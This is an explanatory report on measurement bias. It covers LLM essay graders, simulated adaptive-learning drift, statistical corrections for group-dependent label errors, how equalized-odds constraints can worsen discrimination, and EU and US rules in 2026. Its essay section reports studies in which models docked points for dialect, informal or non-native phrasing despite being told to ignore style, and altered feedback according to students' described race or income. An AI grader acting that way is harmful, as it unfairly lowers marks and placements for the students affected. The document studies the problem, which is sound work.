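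Gayed suggests that the model may be biased or that the bands may be too wide to show real differences in quality, but his data can't distinguish between these explanations. Raters put 43% of the European-language essays and 22% of the East Asian ones in the high band, so the European-language essays in that band are probably nearer its top. If quality is normally distributed in each group, these shares imply that a perfect scorer would show gaps of about 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2 points in the three bands. If the raters' scores also have a reliability of 0.8, the gaps become roughly 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. By this rough calculation, a fair model would have produced about half of the gap in the lower two bands and most of it in the high one.

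### Dialect and style

Researchers can avoid relying on raters by changing an answer's style while keeping its content. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 answers in standard English, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each one with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, then marked all the versions out of 10 and were told to ignore grammar and style.

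| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In maths and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant. This resembles the teachers' experiments, where a vague scale left more room for bias than a specific rubric. The study is good evidence that telling a model to ignore style doesn't make it do so, but the size of the penalty is uncertain because the researchers wrote every answer themselves, and rewriting a formal argument in slang can weaken it. Many writing tests also mark grammar and style on purpose, so some penalty would be correct in those tests.

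Evidence on African American English comes mostly from outside grading. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language* (2026) tested ten models from several parts of the world in housing scenarios. All ten showed more negative associations with speakers of African American Vernacular English as roommates, and nine did with them as neighbours. A similar effect on essay marks is plausible, but researchers would have to measure it.

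Models can also react to what a teacher tells them about a student. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave lower scores when the prompt mentioned a low income or a struggling school. In a newer study, covered by Education Week (2026), researchers attached random descriptions of race, gender, disability and English fluency to 600 eighth-grade essays. Four models changed their written feedback on identical essays. According to The Hechinger Report, lead author Mei Tan thinks the models have picked up human habits, such as softening criticism for some students. The study examined feedback, not marks. Teachers can avoid this problem by leaving out the description, but the student's dialect remains in the essay.

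None of these essay studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so they provide little evidence about how large the gaps are in those models.

### A simulation of small errors that add up

Adaptive teaching software estimates a student's ability from graded answers and picks the next exercise to match. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, October 2026) simulates, without real students, what happens if the grader wrongly rejects some of one group's correct answers.

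The simulation has 10,000 artificial learners, 20% of whom represent people who use non-standard English. Average ability starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 both in this group and among the other learners. The grader rejects 5% of correct answers from the non-standard English group and makes no mistakes with the others. Learners gain most from exercises that match their ability. Each false rejection lowers the software's estimate of a learner's ability, so the learner gets an easier exercise next and learns less from it.

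After 100 exercises, average ability was 0.922 in the correctly graded group and 0.884 in the other, which had improved 9% less. The software's estimates of ability were much lower, at 0.682 and 0.593. When the grader rejected 15% of correct answers, the gap in ability grew from 0.038 to 0.147.

Kamalov and colleagues also proved that in a simplified version there is a threshold above which learners stop improving. The chance of a correct answer is

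1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.7 × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose the software aims for learners to get half of the exercises right, and they learn only from exercises within 0.12 of their ability. A learner has a 52.1% chance of correctly answering an exercise that is 0.12 too easy. If the grader rejects 4% of correct answers, the software records a 50% success rate and treats that difficulty as right. If the grader rejects any more, the software picks exercises that are too easy to teach anything, and the learner's ability slowly declines.

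The threshold is so low because difficulty matters very little in this model. Even the most able learner has only a 67% chance of getting the easiest exercise right, so a few false rejections make a learner look much less able. If the 0.7 in the formula were 2, the threshold would be about 11%.

The 5% error rate also rests on little evidence. The researchers wrote 40 correct answers to short questions, mostly in science, and rewrote each with typical second-language mistakes. They gave both versions to three small language models. One model rejected two of the 40 rewritten answers, and the other two rejected none. The difference is not statistically significant, although the first model was less confident in the rewritten version of 95% of the answers.

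To repair this, the researchers had the software flag learners whose estimates stayed well below those of their peers for five exercises. It then gave each flagged learner a slightly harder exercise and raised the estimate if the answer was correct. This cut the gap to 0.003, whereas setting exercises of random difficulty a tenth of the time left it at 0.035. But the repair also raised the correctly graded group from 0.922 to 0.975, so part of its success came from correcting the software's underestimation of everybody, a fault that real software may not have. Kamalov and colleagues expect recovery to be slower with real students, who may be frustrated by then. A real class may also have a teacher who notices that the exercises are too easy.

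### Where the scores count

According to Aull, software alone scores WritePlacer and WritePlacer ESL, which are part of ACCUPLACER, a set of tests that American colleges use to place new students in courses. If the software underrates a student, they could be sent to a remedial class without anyone having read their essay.

According to The Hechinger Report, ETS says it uses e-rater alone only for practice tests and combines it with human scores in actual exams. How much protection this gives depends on how a test combines the scores. An engine score used only to check the human score never enters the result, but if a test averages one human score and one engine score, half of any gap between them carries into the result.

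Families can find it hard to learn who or what scores the essays on American state tests. A parent who writes the blog wonderingaboutai found a 2021 document reporting that Autoscore, a scoring engine from the testing company Cambium, agreed with human raters better than they agreed with each other. The parent could not find out whether Cambium has since switched to newer language models.

Some teachers already mark essays with ChatGPT or Claude, and companies sell schools grading tools built on such models. In classrooms, the only human review is whatever the teacher chooses to do. Zhang advises schools to evaluate the scores before showing them to students. Schools have little evidence to guide their choice of model because, as *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* points out, there is no common set of essays for comparing scoring systems.

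## Detecting and correcting unequal measurement without a reference standard

Suppose doctors have recorded an illness in 18% of one group and 12% of another. Nobody can tell from these figures alone whether the second group is healthier or doctors miss more of its illness. If there are no false diagnoses,

recorded rate = true rate × share of ill people with a diagnosis

so a recorded rate of 12% fits a true rate of 12% with complete records, 13.3% with nine in ten cases recorded, or 20% with six in ten. More records of the same kind would make the 12% more precise without helping anyone choose between these explanations. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Solving it takes information from outside the records.

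| Outside information | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A better test for some people | A survey that gives everyone a blood test | Expensive, and impossible where no better test exists, as with pain |
| A later outcome | Deaths among patients whom nobody tested | Slow, and treatment can change the outcome |
| Random assignment | The same essay under different names | Measures the effect of the name, but not which mark is correct |
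| An assumption | Both groups are equally ill | Costs nothing, but may be wrong |

A recheck doesn't have to be large. In the earlier example, each group had 1,000 people, 200 of them ill, and doctors had missed 20 cases in the well-recorded group and 80 in the under-recorded one. If researchers tested 200 randomly chosen undiagnosed people from each group, they could expect to find about 5 cases in the first and 18 in the second. The estimated true rate in the under-recorded group would then be the 12% already diagnosed plus 9.1% of the remaining 88%, which comes to 20%, give or take 3 or 4 percentage points. The people tested must be chosen at random, because volunteers may already suspect that they are ill.

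### Clues in the records themselves

Researchers can look for a bad label without outside information. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues train a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' data, separately for Black and White patients with the same label, such as "high cost". They then estimate how many patients the network needs to learn each group. If the numbers differ, the label may describe different kinds of patient in the two groups.

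They tried this on health insurance claims with the three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared (total spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions). A sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, was enough to show that the racial difference among high-risk patients depended on the label. They recommend choosing the label with the smallest difference.

This method can raise a false alarm when an illness really takes different forms in two groups. It can also miss the problem completely if the 120 diagnosed people in the under-recorded group are a random sample of the 200 who are ill, because they will then look just like the diagnosed people in the other group.

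### Correcting labels with known error rates

Developers who know how often the labels are wrong in each group can correct for it. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, work with two error rates for each group. In medical terms, m is the share of ill people recorded as healthy, and f is the share of healthy people recorded as ill. It follows from these definitions that

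true rate = (recorded rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

With no false diagnoses, f is 0. The records miss 10% of true cases in the well-recorded group (m = 0.1), so its true rate is 0.18 ÷ 0.9 = 20%. They miss 40% in the under-recorded group (m = 0.4), so its true rate is 0.12 ÷ 0.6 = 20%.

This corrects a group's overall rate. To train a model that predicts each person's risk, Wang and colleagues replace the ordinary penalties for wrong predictions with

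penalty if recorded as ill = [(1 − f) × penalty if ill − m × penalty if healthy] ÷ (1 − m − f)

penalty if recorded as healthy = [(1 − m) × penalty if healthy − f × penalty if ill] ÷ (1 − m − f)

As in Akpinar and colleagues' repair for lost features, these penalties average out to those the model would have received on the true labels.

In the example, each diagnosed person in the under-recorded group counts as 1.67 ill people and −0.67 healthy people, so the 120 diagnosed people count as 200 ill people and −80 healthy ones. Adding the 880 people without a diagnosis gives 800 healthy people, the correct number. In the well-recorded group, the 180 diagnosed people count as 200 ill people and −20 healthy ones, and adding the other 820 people again gives 800 healthy people.

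The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If doctors had recorded 75% of the second group's cases but a developer assumed they had recorded 60%, the developer would estimate a rate of 20% when the true rate was 16%.

The method also assumes that errors are random among people in the same group with the same true label. Suppose that 100 of the 200 ill people in the under-recorded group have clear signs and 100 have faint ones, and that doctors diagnose 90 of those with clear signs and 30 of those with faint signs. Doctors have recorded 60% of cases overall, but dividing each number by 0.6 gives 150 cases with clear signs and 50 with faint ones. The total is correct, but the method estimates only half the true risk for people with faint signs, whom doctors were most likely to miss.

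Wang and colleagues also propose estimating the error rates from the faulty labels. They train a model on those labels, then look for people recorded as healthy whose predicted probability of illness is at least as high as that of a typical person recorded as ill. The identification problem remains. If only 60% of the patients with the clearest signs have a diagnosis, doctors may have missed the other 40%, or those patients may be healthy.

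To test their methods, they randomly flipped some of the labels in datasets on income, crime, credit and law students. The table shows results for census data on income. The gap is the difference between women and men in either the true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the model finds) or the false positive rate, whichever difference is larger. They trained all the models to keep this gap small.

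| Training labels | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 0.5 |
| Damaged, no correction | 76.1% | 8.4 |
| Damaged, corrected with the true error rates | 81.2% | 1.5 |
| Damaged, corrected with estimated error rates | 76.0% | 1.4 |
| Original, corrected with estimated error rates | 77.0% | 3.5 |

In the last row, applying the correction to labels that nobody had damaged lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points and widened the gap. The original labels may contain errors, but the researchers had to treat them as correct. Wang and colleagues caution that "correcting" accurate labels could increase inequality.

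On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people, the correction widened the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points even when it used the true error rates. A variant that needs only the sum of the two error rates cut the gap to zero, with an accuracy of 70%. But a model that approved everyone would be about as accurate, because about 70% of the people in the dataset are good credit risks.

### Modelling the true value

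Instead of applying fixed error rates, researchers can model how the records came about. A *measurement model* treats the true value as an unobserved quantity that influences what people record. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, built one for diabetes. Leaving out a small random term, it is

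severity = prediction from the person's features + random variation

ill if severity is at least 0

diagnosed if severity is at least t

where t is 0.21 for people with health insurance and 0.38 for people without it. The idea is that uninsured people need worse symptoms before they get a diagnosis. Nobody can learn t from diagnoses alone. Mikhaeil and colleagues set it using earlier research, in which 16% of insured Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 29% of uninsured ones.

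In this model, the log-odds of having diabetes are the log-odds of having a diagnosis plus t. A person with a 10% chance of having a diagnosis has a 12.1% chance of having diabetes if insured and 14.0% if uninsured. The model also implies that doctors mostly miss mild cases. Among uninsured people with diabetes, they would miss about 30% of those with a 5% risk based on their features, but only 19% of those with a 50% risk. If doctors actually miss cases at random, this model will distribute the missed cases wrongly, just as the fixed correction does when doctors mostly miss mild cases.

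Mikhaeil and colleagues tested the model on the American health survey that gave everyone a blood test, hiding the test results during training. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated risk, and adding insurance status as a feature made their predictions worse. The measurement model did about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. But the figures of 16% and 29% came from the same national survey, so this was an easier test than a clinic would face. Those figures also came from blood tests, so the method still relies on a reference standard from elsewhere.

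Repeated records can show how noisy each one is, as second test scores did in the studies of teachers' marks. They can't reveal a skew that all the records share. Mikhaeil and colleagues illustrate this with simulated arrests at two different times:

behaviour = β × policing + other causes

arrests = α × policing + γ × behaviour + noise

Here policing means the level of enforcement in a person's neighbourhood. Substituting the first line into the second shows that arrests rise by α + β × γ for each unit of policing. A researcher can estimate this sum but not α, β or γ separately. If the sum is 0.5, the arrest data fit equally well whether behaviour is unrelated to policing (β = 0 and α = 0.5) or people in heavily policed areas also offend more (β = 0.2, γ = 0.4 and α = 0.42).

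With roughly correct values of β and γ, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained on actual behaviour, and its errors were unrelated to policing. When β was wrong, it again overrated people from some neighbourhoods and underrated people from others.

Adding different kinds of measure helps only if at least one is known to work equally well for everyone. If three measures of pain show gaps of 5, 5 and 9 points between two groups, at least one must be skewed, but the true gap could be 5, 9 or something else.

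When nobody knows the right value for such a parameter, researchers can try a range. If doctors record between 50% and 90% of cases in the group with a recorded rate of 12%, the true rate would be between 13% and 24%. A clinic that screens groups with a true rate above 10% would screen this group anywhere in that range. If the clinic's cut-off is 15%, the decision depends on whether doctors record fewer than 80% of cases, which may be easier to find out than the exact percentage they record.

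### When the records are people's judgements

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply similar reasoning to the people who label training data. They split their errors into three parts:

labelling error = difficulty of the item + habits of the labeller + circumstances at the time

A blurred image is difficult for everybody, a labeller without medical training may repeat the same mistake, and a tired labeller may make a mistake only once. To separate these sources of error, several people have to label the same items, and label some of them more than once. The framework also allows for tasks where people can reasonably disagree about the correct answer, such as deciding whether a remark is offensive.

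In a case study by Chew and colleagues, four people judged whether one sentence followed from another for 500 pairs of sentences. Two months later, they assessed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. They disagreed more on some items than others, but some judges were also consistently stricter, and certain pairs tended to accept each other's answers. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement came from stable differences in interpretation. With only four people, the estimates of how much people differ are very uncertain. The researchers also point out that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut or learned from the same instructions.

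To study unequal measurement, one could model the ratings with a term for how each rater treats each group. Suppose three raters mark group B's essays 0, 0.4 and 0.8 points too low relative to group A's. The model can show that the raters differ, but not which of them is fair, and it can't detect an error that all three share.

### How equal error rates can make things worse

Many developers try to make a model fair by imposing *equalized odds*, which requires it to flag the same share of ill people in every group, and likewise the same share of healthy people. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* (Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, 2021) shows that this requirement can increase discrimination when the outcome is mismeasured.

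In the running example, the model in the next table is equally accurate in both groups, and the undiagnosed ill people are a random sample of all ill people.

| People the model flags | Well-recorded group | Under-recorded group |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who are ill | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Among those who are healthy | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Among those with a diagnosis | 144 of 180 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
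| Among those without a diagnosis | 96 of 820 (11.7%) | 144 of 880 (16.4%) |

Of the 144 people in the last row, 64 are ill, but an auditor who has only the files will count all 144 as false alarms and conclude that the model raises too many false alarms in the under-recorded group.

If the developer withdraws flags at random in the under-recorded group until the measured false alarm rates match, the share of that group's ill people whom the model flags will fall from 80% to 57%. Raising the cut-off would do less damage because it would remove the flags with the lowest scores first, but it could still remove flags from some ill people.

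Full equalized odds would not allow this, because the rates among diagnosed people must also match. The developer could instead make the model worse in the well-recorded group by adding random flags and withdrawing a few existing ones. To match the 16.4%, the model would have to flag about 15% of that group's healthy people instead of 10%, without finding any more ill people.

Wang and colleagues produced a similar effect with the census data. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random, left the men's unchanged, and required equal true positive rates. The false positive rate rose from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men. The model's accuracy for men fell from 80% to 73%. Earlier work they cite found that fairness constraints can help when label errors are equally common in every group.

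They also give a formula for the gap that remains when a model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels:

true gap = (share flagged among recorded ill − share flagged among recorded healthy) × difference in m

where the true gap is the difference between the groups in the share of ill people flagged. For the earlier model that flags exactly the people with a diagnosis, the formula correctly gives (1 − 0) × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.3.

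However, the formula assumes that the model flags ill and healthy people with the same record equally often. A model that copies diagnoses meets this assumption, but the one in the table flags 80% of ill people without a diagnosis and 10% of healthy people. Wang and colleagues use the same assumption to correct their fairness constraints, so those corrections can also go wrong. Auditors therefore need to know which cases went unrecorded as well as how many.

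### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for *high-risk* systems. These include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems that affect access to education, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, a summary for IT teams. Article 10 of the Act covers the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems.

The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers errors in labels. It requires appropriate practices for labelling and for stating assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which would cover the choice of spending as a measure of illness. Developers must also examine their data for possible biases and take steps against them, and the data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". But the article gives no method for finding errors when no reference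 standard exists, and no limit on how many are acceptable. A developer who compared a model only with its own recorded labels could therefore honestly report finding no problem.

These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of amendments that took effect in July, reports that the start date for many high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

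The same law widened an exception for sensitive data. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, developers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended the permission to organisations that use these systems and to other kinds of AI. Correcting with separate error rates for each group, like race adjustment, requires knowing each person's group. The exception can allow the use of that information, but it doesn't supply the error rates.

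In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, these can be software or paper triage flowcharts, as long as they relate to clinical decisions. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify relevant tools and reduce the risk of discrimination.

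In June, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) gave notice that a federal court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but that the rest of the rule, including this part, remained in force. It is uncertain how firmly HHS will enforce it. In 2025, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had changed its priorities, reorganised and removed several online compliance resources.

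The American rule doesn't specifically require anyone to check labels. Its general ban could cover discrimination that results from a biased label, but its duty to search for risky tools covers only tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. The search would not cover a model that used only laboratory results, even if its labels were badly biased. The duty also falls on hospitals, which often can't see how a company labelled its training data, whereas Article 10 will apply to the developers who chose the labels.
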